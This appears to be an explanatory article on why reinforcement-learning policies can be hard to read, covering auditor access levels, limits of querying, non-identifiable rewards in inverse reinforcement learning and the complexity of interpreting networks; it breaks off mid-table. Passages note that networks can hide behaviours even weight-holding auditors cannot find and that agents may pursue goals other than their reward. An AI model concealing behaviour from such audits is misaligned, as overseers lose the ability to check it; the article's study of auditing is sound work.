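# Opaque reinforcement-learning policies: why some agents' policies cannot be read, and what people do about it

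## Policies, and two reasons why one cannot be read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment, such as a game, a factory floor, or a person typing into a chat window. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes (and remembers) to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. Engineers have trained policies to play Atari games and to move simulated robots, and chatbot developers use the same family of methods to tune language models.

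People who regulate such an agent, compete with it or share a road with it often want to read its policy, but often cannot. The policy may be private, so that they can see only what the agent does. Or it may be fully open to inspection but too large or tangled for anyone to follow. People commonly call both cases a "black box", which is unfortunate because a solution to one may not help with the other.

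### Agents, rewards and policies

At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and sends back a new observation, along with a number, the reward. The full condition of the environment at a given moment is its state. In the simplest case the agent sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action, with no further influence from the past. A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the probability of a whole run through an MDP as a product:

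p(run) = p₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here p₀ gives the chance of each starting state s₀, and the product runs over the time steps t. The policy π gives the chance that the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. P gives the chance of each next state, and R gives the chance of each reward. Only π belongs to the agent. Knowing π perfectly gives an observer only one of the three factors multiplied at each step.

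The agent's success over a run is its return, the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so reaching the reward sooner gives a slightly higher return. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

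Many training methods use a second quantity, the action-value function Q. For a policy π, Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. An agent that knew Q for the best possible policy would only have to take the action with the largest value in each state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates this function through small corrections (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′.

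When there are few states, Q fits in a table that a person can print and consult. Engineers replace the table with a neural network when the states are numerous or continuous. A policy computed by a network with several layers is called a deep policy. No one writes the rule down at any stage, and nothing in the correction formula favours rules that people can follow.

Often the agent sees only part of the state, and the problem is then a partially observable MDP. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the view of a door could match many different places, each of which may call for a different action. To deal with this, the agent keeps a memory, an internal state that it updates after every action and observation and feeds to its policy in place of the observation alone. The simplest internal state is a log of everything the agent has seen and done. The ideal one is a belief state, which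 assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. Computing a belief state exactly is infeasible for most problems, so engineers commonly use a recurrent network, which carries a compressed summary from one step to the next. Memory makes the policy harder for an outsider to read, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on the agent's internal state.

### What reading a policy could mean

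A person who asks to read a policy might want to predict the agent's next action or to follow the computation that produces it. They might also want to know the agent's long-run behaviour, meaning where it ends up after a thousand steps and how often it fails on the way. Some people mainly want to know what the agent is aiming at.

Someone can easily have one kind of knowledge about a policy, such as how it computes its actions, what it will do next, or how often it fails, without having another. A passenger who has ridden the same automated bus every day for a year may predict its braking very well and have no idea how the bus computes it. A patient engineer could follow every multiplication in a network for one input and still be unable to predict its output for the next. A safety inspector might know a vehicle's crash rate from ten thousand recorded trips and still not know what it will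 do at the coming junction.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of "simulatability", the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term for how well a person can work through a model by hand. One is how hard it is to reproduce the computation of a single action, and the other is how hard it is to read the whole policy. For example, a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, takes a long time to read if it has thousands of branches, but any one decision uses only a short path through it. Saulières, who surveys more than 250 papers, sorts explanation methods by whether they explain the whole policy, one stretch of interaction with the environment, or one action in one situation.

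An agent's aims don't fit neatly into either scheme, because a policy is a rule for acting and, even written out in full, doesn't include the reward. Someone who wants to know the policy's purpose has to infer it from the agent's behaviour or find out how the developers trained the agent.

### A policy of nine numbers

A small example makes these differences concrete. MountainCar is a standard test problem in which a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state consists of two numbers, the position p and the velocity v, and there are three actions: push left, coast, and push right. Kohler and colleagues print a complete policy for this problem, which computes one score per action:

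left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The agent takes the action with the highest score. Three states, worked out by hand, show the rule in use.

| Position | Velocity | Left | Coast | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0.44 | push right |
| −0.5 | −0.03 | 1.02 | −1.21 | 0.19 | push left |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 | coast |

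Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a car at rest pushes right. If it is already rolling left at 0.03 per step, it pushes left, away from the flag, which builds up height for the next run. A reader can work out with a little algebra that the score for "right" exceeds the score for "left" whenever the velocity v is greater than 0.0443p + 0.0133, where p is the position. At position −0.5 the threshold is about −0.009, so the car pushes right unless it is rolling left faster than 0.009 per step. At position 0.3, not far from the flag at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.027. A car that arrives there more slowly pushes left and goes back for another run, even though it is still moving towards the flag. The car coasts only when it is moving fast to the right.

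This policy can be read, in the sense that anyone with a pocket calculator can predict each action and follow the computation behind it. Kohler and colleagues obtain their linear policies by fitting a regression to the choices of a trained network, so the three scores only rank the actions. They are easy to mistake for values of Q, but they do not forecast reward.

The same paper prints a second version of the program without the three formulas. This version loads the policy from a file and calls a function named "predict", which takes the state and returns an action. Kohler and colleagues print both versions to show why they translate policies into a common form before comparing them, but the listings also show how privacy can make a policy opaque. Someone who is only allowed to call the function cannot read the policy, however simple it is, but could understand it within minutes of opening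 the file.

Publishing all of a policy's numbers helps a reader much less when the network is large. Seaquest is an Atari game about a submarine. In the version that Kohler and colleagues use, the agent receives 180 numbers and chooses among 18 actions. A fairly modest network for it, with two inner layers of 256 units each, would hold about 117,000 numbers, compared with nine in the MountainCar policy. Each multiplication would be as easy as those above, but the intermediate results would have no names such as "position" or "velocity", and a reader who worked through them all would be unlikely to remember the purpose of the early steps.

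### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

The distinction between a rule that someone withholds and a rule that nobody can understand is older than current research on reinforcement learning. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) examines systems that classify and rank people and messages, such as spam filters and credit scoring. It distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. With small changes, the scheme also applies to agents that act step by step in an environment, although Burrell was not writing about them.

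Secrecy becomes opacity from private access, where an observer cannot read even a simple policy because nobody allows them to see it. The opacity of algorithms and scale becomes opacity from complexity, where everything about the policy is open but an observer still cannot read it because of its size, its form or its interplay with the environment. Technical illiteracy is a fact about the reader. The three MountainCar formulas are meaningless to somebody who never learned algebra. Disclosure or a shorter formula would not help that person much, but a teacher or a translation into plain words would. Illiteracy is better kept apart from the other two, because it can accompany either of them and because calling a policy "readable" does not specify who can read it.

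Privacy and complexity vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The MountainCar policy, printed as three formulas | Trained networks in a public collection |
| Private | The same MountainCar policy behind a "predict" function | A commercial language model that outsiders can only send text to |

The public collection in the table is the Stable-Baselines3 zoo, from which anyone can download trained agents. Kohler and colleagues took their networks from it. They had every weight, but they judged such networks too complex to interpret directly and set about replacing them with simpler programs.

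The commercial language model counts as a policy here because it takes the conversation so far as its observation and produces the next piece of text as its action. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors of the most advanced models can often only send inputs and receive outputs, and even that access is at the developer's discretion. If the developer published the weights, the model would move from the bottom row of the table to the top row but stay in the right-hand column.

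The columns are not sharply separated, because complexity is a matter of degree and does not depend only on the type of model. Kohler and colleagues repeat Lipton's point that a compact neural network may be easier for a person to read than a very deep decision tree, although trees are usually considered more readable.

### What an observer is allowed to see

Privacy has degrees too, and they determine which methods an observer can use. The weakest position is observation access, where the observer watches what the agent does in the situations it happens to meet. Someone who watches the MountainCar agent only on its successful runs might never see the car approach the flag slowly, and so would not learn that the agent turns back at position 0.3 when its velocity is 0.01.

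With query access, the observer can choose situations and see which action the policy takes in each. For example, one query at position 0.3 and velocity 0.01 returns "left", so the observer knows what the policy does there. Writers on AI audits usually start their scale of access at this level, which they call black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define it as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model. That ranking omits the bystander, who cannot submit queries. A scale for reinforcement learning should include the bystander, because people can watch many agents that they cannot query.

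How much of a policy queries can reveal depends on the number of possible inputs. A grid of 100 positions and 100 velocities covers the MountainCar policy quite finely with 10,000 queries. For the 180 inputs of Seaquest, trying only two values of each would take 2¹⁸⁰ queries, a number with 55 digits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that samples cannot efficiently cover the input space of language models either, so the result depends on the techniques the evaluator uses to elicit behaviour. Querying is harder still if the agent has memory, because a proper query is then a whole history of observations and actions, and the observer needs some way to reset the agent between histories.

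Some owners release a little more than the chosen action, such as the probability that the policy assigns to each action. The auditing literature calls this grey-box access, a loose term that can also cover some of the network's internal signals. Seeing the probabilities can make rare actions much easier to detect. Suppose a policy takes a dangerous action one time in a hundred in a given situation. An observer who sees only the chosen actions needs about 300 repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous one at least once, whereas an observer who sees the probabilities can find it immediately.

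An observer with weight access has the network's parameters and can run, measure and alter the network. This corresponds to what Casper and colleagues call white-box access, which includes the weights, the internal activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer), the gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the inputs or weights) and the ability to train the model further. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor may run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its parameters. By their account, an auditor who can only submit queries cannot study internal mechanisms, search for failures using gradients, or uncover dormant abilities by further training.

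Training records include the source code, the data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. For a reinforcement-learning agent, they also include the reward function and the training environments. Casper and colleagues call access to these records outside-the-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats black-box, grey-box and white-box access as cumulative, and outside-the-box access as separate from them. A regulator could have the complete reward function without the weights, or the reverse. The records are the natural place to start when investigating what an agent aims at, since the weights contain no statement of the reward. However, they show what the developers rewarded, and the agent may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training.

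Explanation methods differ in how much access they need to a policy's internals. Saulières separates model-specific methods, which exploit the construction of a particular kind of policy, from model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box and work from its behaviour or from a simpler stand-in. Researchers often apply model-agnostic methods for convenience, to networks they trained themselves and could open at any time. An auditor who has only an interface can use some of the same methods, but cannot look inside the network when the results are ambiguous.

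### Short rules in complicated surroundings

Even a short policy can leave an observer unable to predict an agent's later actions. In the product formula for an MDP, the policy contributes one factor at each step and the environment contributes the others, and the resulting state is the input to the next step. An observer can therefore predict the first action from the policy alone, but predicting the fiftieth also requires predicting the environment's previous forty-nine responses, including any effects of chance or other agents.

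Even the MountainCar formulas can't be fully understood without knowing the environment. In the printed program, the inputs are the first and second entries of a list, and a reader has to know the environment to tell that they are position and velocity. Pushing left while rolling left looks like a mistake to anyone who knows only that the flag is on the right. It makes sense once the reader knows the shape of the hill and the weakness of the engine, but neither is among the nine numbers. To find out which starting points lead to the flag, and after how many swings, one has to run the policy in the environment or reason about the two together.

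Predicting where a policy will take the agent is easy in MountainCar, because the environment is a short program. A busy road is more complicated, and even a three-line rule for driving on one could have consequences that nobody would foresee from reading it. Saulières's survey has a separate branch for work on human-readable MDPs, which aims to let people understand what information the agent receives, which actions it can take and how the environment responds. If a team simplifies the policy but not the environment, people may get better at predicting single actions but barely any better at predicting where the agent ends up.

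## What can be proved about the limits of reading a policy

Some obstacles to reading a policy come from poor tools or too little data, and better methods may remove them. Others are mathematical. A proof that an observer cannot learn something from a given kind of access applies to every possible method, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Much of the work of applying such a proof is checking whether those assumptions fit a real agent.

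### One exception among a trillion states

A warehouse robot might receive n yes-or-no readings, such as whether a door is open or a person is ahead, and have two actions, "go" and "stop". One version of the robot goes in every state, and another goes in every state except one, where it stops. An observer who never sees either robot in that state will have identical records of both, so no analysis of the records can tell them apart. The same is true of any two policies that agree in every situation the observer has seen, however much they differ elsewhere. This is also a problem for anyone who trains a copy on such records, because a small mistake can lead the copy into situations that the records do not cover.

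An observer who can query the policy still has to search for the exception one state at a time. With n readings there are 2ⁿ states, and an answer of "go" rules out only the state queried. The answer doesn't indicate how close the exception is, so the observer cannot repeatedly halve the remaining possibilities, as one does when looking up a word in a dictionary. If the exception is equally likely to be in any state, finding it takes (2ⁿ + 1)/2 queries on average, or about half the number of states, regardless of the order in which the observer tries them.

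| Yes-or-no readings | States | Average number of queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 512 | half a second |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 524,000 | 9 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 18 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster would let the observer handle only ten more readings in the same time.

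Queries can still show that exceptions are probably rare. If a million randomly chosen states all return "go", the observer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three states in a million are exceptions. With 40 readings, up to about 3.3 million states could still be exceptions. This may be good enough if the robot meets its states more or less at random and an occasional wrong stop does little harm. It does not protect against somebody who knows an exception and can arrange for the robot to meet it.

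The calculation assumes that the observer knows nothing about how the policy is built. Suppose instead that the robot stops whenever three particular readings have particular values, whatever the other 37 are. One state in eight is then an exception, and random queries find one after about eight attempts. Such knowledge greatly shortens the search, but the observer has to get it from another source, such as the developer, the training records or the weights.

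Now suppose the owner hands over the policy, written as a decision tree. The first node tests whether the first reading matches the exceptional state. If it does not, the robot goes. If it does, the next node tests the second reading, and so on. The tree has 40 tests and 41 endpoints, only one of which is labelled "stop". A reader can find the exceptional state by tracing the branch from that endpoint back to the top and noting the reading required at each test. This takes a few minutes, while finding the state by querying the policy would take 17 years.

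### Why a fully known policy does not reveal a goal

An observer who knows what a policy does in every state might try to infer the reward the agent is pursuing, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Standard methods assume that the agent pursues its reward well, with at most random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what happens without that assumption. They had human preferences in mind, but their mathematics applies to any policy.

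Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows both π and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even so, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the pair compatible with π. To prove this, let the planner output π whatever reward function it receives.

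Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the pair produces the observed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state, 0 for any other | The observed action always has the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that the policy takes, 0 for any other | The observed action always has the lowest reward |
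| Indifferent: outputs the observed policy regardless of reward | 0 everywhere | The reward plays no part |

The agent is perfectly rational under the greedy reading, perfectly irrational under the anti-greedy reading, and without a goal under the indifferent reading.

Reversing the sign works for sensible explanations too. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is the same policy. Most people would say that the MountainCar agent is trying to reach the flag and doing it well. An agent that is trying to avoid the flag, but always plans as if it wanted the opposite, would push the car exactly as the first agent does at every position and velocity.

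These alternatives matter to anyone who plans to act on the inferred goal, for instance by building an assistant that pursues it. Regret is the difference between the best return someone could have obtained and the return they did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for every course of action, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the worst possible. If behaviour rules out no reward function, the assistant cannot rule out the one that makes its own regret this high.

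### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help an observer rule out the anti-greedy and indifferent readings, even though these may seem contrived. Scientists rely on this preference, known as Occam's razor, when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

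Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The contrived pairs are only slightly longer than the policy. Suppose the shortest program for π takes 10,000 bits. Another few dozen bits might turn it into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or into a reward function that gives 1 for each observed action. The contrived pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs, and the true pair can be shorter by only a small margin, if at all. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds very little length, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer a goal to its opposite.

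Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the sensible pair is considerably longer than the contrived ones. It has to include the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this with evidence that people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier judgements, about what is rational. The conjecture is less convincing for an artificial agent, whose training program and reward function may both be short, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

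One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, take little code. That seems fair, since designing the special language would require already knowing the answer. They also show that counting running time as well as program length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three contrived pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as an agent that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

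### Assumptions that would narrow the answer

People constantly judge each other's aims, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they specify what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which goals are likely. An observer who assumes that an agent's mistakes are random, and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, can dismiss the anti-greedy reading. The agent's behaviour could not confirm this assumption, because the anti-greedy reading predicts the same actions.

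Looking inside the agent can supply some of what is missing. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice calls, and the hand ends. She may want to win the money, and call because her cards make a win likely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and call because his confidence makes her think he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the two programs can see the difference.

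The example depends on its variables having accurate names, such as "board" and "P_win". A trained network has no such labels, so a researcher would first have to establish which internal quantity represents the chance of winning. If Alice were human, the researcher could also watch her on another evening, when she knew what Bob was holding. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, interpreting her behavior that evening would involve its own normative assumptions.

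For an artificial agent, unlike a person, the training program can serve as evidence. The program is a planner, since it takes a reward function and returns a policy. A regulator with access to the code and the reward function therefore already has one decomposition of the policy into a planner and a reward, although the trained agent may not be pursuing the reward that its developers chose.

### What stays open when the planner is known

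*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly how much a policy reveals about the reward under each of the three planners that researchers assume most often. An optimal agent takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes takes every action but prefers good ones. It takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the optimal action-value function and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

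Randomness in an agent's choices can reveal how much it prefers one action to another. If a Boltzmann-rational agent takes one action nine times as often as another, their values differ by ln 9 divided by β, or about 2.2/β. An optimal agent would take the better action every time, so its choices would not show how much worse the other was. Skalse and Abate prove that the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent determines how its reward function ranks all possible policies in that environment. An optimal agent's policy, even if it shows every action that ties for best, determines only which policies are best, except in trivially small problems and a few special cases.

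Even with the ranking fixed, many reward functions remain, and some look very different from each other. Potential shaping can turn one into another. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends on where the run started.

An agent moves along a corridor from A to B and from B to a flag, where the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the flag, so the return from A is 0.9. Shaping this reward with a potential Φ of 2 at B and 0 elsewhere gives a second reward function. Under it, the step from A to B earns 1.8 and the step from B to the flag earns −1, so the return from A is again 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. Waiting one step at B lowers the return from B by 0.1 under both functions, from 1 to 0.9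 under the first and from −1 to −1.1 under the second. Both functions rank the actions the same way, so the agent behaves identically, even though the second rewards it for reaching B and penalizes it for reaching the flag.

The other transformation moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose pulling a lever leads to a left or right room with equal chances, and the run ends there. Rewards of 1 in each room give the same average as 3 on the left and −1 on the right. An agent that could take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 instead would prefer the lever under either set of rewards.

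The two reward functions can favour different choices when the environment changes. If a new lever leads to the right-hand room nine times out of ten, it is still worth 1 under the first pair of rewards, but −0.6 under the second, which makes the certain 0.5 the better choice. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general: for each of the three standard planners, a reward function inferred under one set of environment dynamics may be as wrong as possible under another, however slight the difference. A slight difference can have a large effect when the rewards are very large. Rewards of 1,000,001 on the left and −999,999 on the right also average 1, but if the chance of the left-hand room falls from 0.5 to 0.499, the average drops to −1,999. With rewards of 3 and −1, the same change lowers the average by only 0.004. An observer who could rule out enormous rewards could therefore limit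 the error caused by small changes, but doing so would require another assumption that cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

Wrong assumptions about the planner can also mislead an observer. According to Skalse and Abate, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can misjudge β and still recover the correct ranking of policies. If the agent takes the best actions most often but doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, the observer can still recover which policies are best. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error. Under any of the three standard assumptions, even the smallest mistake about the discount factor or the environment's dynamics can produce a badly wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising, because engineers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily and outsiders may find it hard to reconstruct. These theorems describe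 the worst case and do not estimate how often it occurs. Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can be equally harmful, but that result relies on reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely.

An observer who can run experiments can learn more about an agent's rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that the right experiments can. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set is just the first shifted and rescaled. Ambiguity is more serious when it arises because the agent never had to make a choice in the observed environment that would reveal which rewards it has. Amin and Singh show that an observer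 who can design environments freely can eliminate this kind with a small, logarithmic number of them.

The setting generously assumes that the agent is optimal, that its reward depends only on the state it reaches, and that it works out a new optimal policy for each environment. A mouse in a maze may do something like this, but a trained network with fixed weights applies the same rule in every environment. To repeat the experiment on such a network, someone would have to retrain it in each new environment with the same reward function, and anyone able to do that could probably look up the reward function.

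### What the weights leave hard to find

Weight access removes the obstacle in the one-exception example, at least when the policy is a decision tree. Neural networks are harder to read, in a precise sense set out in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, by Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020). The paper compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a decision, given complete access to the model. Like the warehouse robot's policy, the models take n yes-or-no inputs and return one of two answers.

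Suppose the robot has just stopped. A minimum-change query tests whether changing at most k of its readings could have made it go. A sufficient reason is a set of readings that guarantees the stop, whatever the others are. If "person ahead" and "carrying a load" together form a sufficient reason, the robot stops in every state that includes both. A query can test whether a given set of readings is sufficient, or whether any sufficient set has at most k members. A counting query fixes some readings and counts the remaining states in which the robot stops. With "person ahead" fixed and the other 39 readings free, there are 2³⁹ states, and a safety inspector would want the robot to stop in all of them. If the count is lower, the difference is the number of states in which the robot drives on towards a person.

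Barceló and colleagues study decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks. Their decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches can merge, and in which no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. A multilayer network passes its inputs through one or more inner layers before producing an output.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
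|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of readings sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k readings? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists generally regard as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most experts believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can check a counterexample quickly, but proving that none exists is hard. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for someone who could solve NP-complete problems instantly.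 #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and experts believe they are harder still.

The easy entries have simple methods. A program can count the states in which a decision diagram stops by starting at the endpoints and working towards the top, combining the counts of the two branches at each question. The count for the one-exception tree is 1. A program can answer a minimum-change query for a perceptron by sorting the readings by how strongly each supports the current action, reversing the k strongest, and checking whether the action changes.

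Multilayer networks are hard to read because they can contain any logical formula. A unit in such a network typically outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With inputs of 0 or 1, the unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) outputs 1 only when all n inputs are 1. A designer can turn any formula into a network of similar size by connecting such units. If the robot's exceptional state is the one in which all 40 readings are "yes", a single unit can detect it, and a reader might well recognise that unit. But a designer could also build a network that stops the robot only when the readings solve a large logic puzzle. Even with all the weights, a reader would then have to solve the puzzle to find the exceptional state. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, there are hidden behaviours that even someone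 with every weight cannot feasibly find.

The table supports the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks, but it does not show which of the two simpler types is better. Finding a small sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, while exact counting is easier for decision diagrams. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently estimate the count for a perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks. An inspector who can accept an estimate therefore has a reason to prefer a perceptron to a deep network, which the exact counting results alone do not provide.

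They also compare shallow and deep networks. The ordinary complexity classes show no difference between them, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer scale and an additional unproved assumption about how its levels relate, they show that minimum-change queries are harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, provided that the weights do not have too many digits. The general result compares 3t + 3 layers with 9t + 27, for any whole number t from 1 upwards, so it does not establish that each extra layer makes a network harder to interpret.

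### Limiting the questions to situations that occur

All these queries cover every combination of readings, including impossible ones. A warehouse robot's stop might have a short, useful explanation that holds in every situation that could arise, but still lack a short sufficient reason because of an impossible combination, such as a door that is both open and shut. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study what happens when the queries consider only realistic inputs in *Hard to Explain*. They add a second model, a detector that labels each input as realistic or not, and ignore the inputs it rejects.

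Restricting an explanation to the states a detector accepts does not, in general, make it easier to compute, even though there are fewer states to consider. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a decision with this restriction is at least as hard as answering the same kind of query about the detector. If the detector is a multilayer network, a minimum-change query about a decision tree goes from solvable in polynomial time to NP-complete, and counting goes from polynomial time to #P-complete. For a perceptron, finding a small sufficient reason goes from polynomial time to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Minimum-change queries about a perceptron become NP-complete even when the detector is another perceptron. When the policy and the detector are both decision diagrams, the queries do not move into a harder class.

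Amir and colleagues write about classifiers, but their result bears directly on policies. The situations an agent meets depend on the environment and on the agent's own earlier actions, and an accurate description of those situations may be far more complicated than the policy. Replacing a network with a tree makes questions about arbitrary states easier to answer. But if the inspector cares only about states that can occur, and needs a network to detect them, the questions become computationally hard again. The framework also assumes that somebody can build this detector, which Amir and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice.

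### Hard in general, easy in particular

An NP-completeness result applies to a whole class of models, and a class counts as hard even if only some of its members are. The proofs build networks that encode difficult puzzles. Training on a warehouse task might never produce a similar network, and a method that fails on the puzzle networks might work on a particular trained one. Both Barceló and colleagues and Amir and colleagues list this focus on the worst case among the limitations of their work. Hardness also describes what happens as models grow. If a network has only 20 yes-or-no readings, a computer can answer any of the queries about its actions in seconds by checking all 1,048,576 states.

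The queries each concern a single decision. The hardness results also apply in general to questions about whole runs, such as whether the robot will ever reach the loading bay, because a run can consist of a single step. The reassuring results for trees do not carry over to whole runs, because the answer then also depends on how the warehouse responds. In some environments, such as the puzzle game Sokoban, the task itself is computationally hard.

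Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability, and the two can differ. By their measure, a decision tree with a million endpoints is easy to interpret, because the work grows in step with the size of the tree. That suits software that checks trees extracted from networks, but it doesn't help a person who has to read one. A rule that anybody can understand from one sentence may also need a huge tree. If a robot stops whenever an odd number of its 40 readings are "yes", a decision tree for that rule needs 2⁴⁰ endpoints, about a trillion. Changing any single reading changes the action, so every path has to include a question about each one. If branches may merge, 79 questions are enough.

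## Watching, querying and copying a private policy from outside

Anyone who can watch an agent act can use its behavior to train a copy of its private policy, predict what it will do next, or write a readable description of its habits. Proofs show that there are limits to what observed behavior can establish in the worst case, but researchers have made good progress with particular agents, most of them small.

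### A copy that drifts off course

The simplest way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning. The observer records pairs of states and actions, then uses supervised learning to train a network to output the recorded action for each state. The observer doesn't need to know the rewards or interact with the agent.

One mistake by a copied policy can lead to others, because each action helps to determine the next state, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. Suppose the original policy keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A copy that steers slightly too far right will soon have a view of the road that the original never had. The records of the original's driving contain no example of how to get back from there, so the copy's next action may be worse.

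Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copy's total error can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is in states that the original visits. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is about εt, as long as this is small. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later step is wrong too. Adding up εt over an episode of T steps gives about εT²/2 wrong steps, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the copy always recovered after five wrong steps, the total would be about 5εT, which only doubles when the length doubles.

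| Episode length | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, recovery after five |
|---|---|---|
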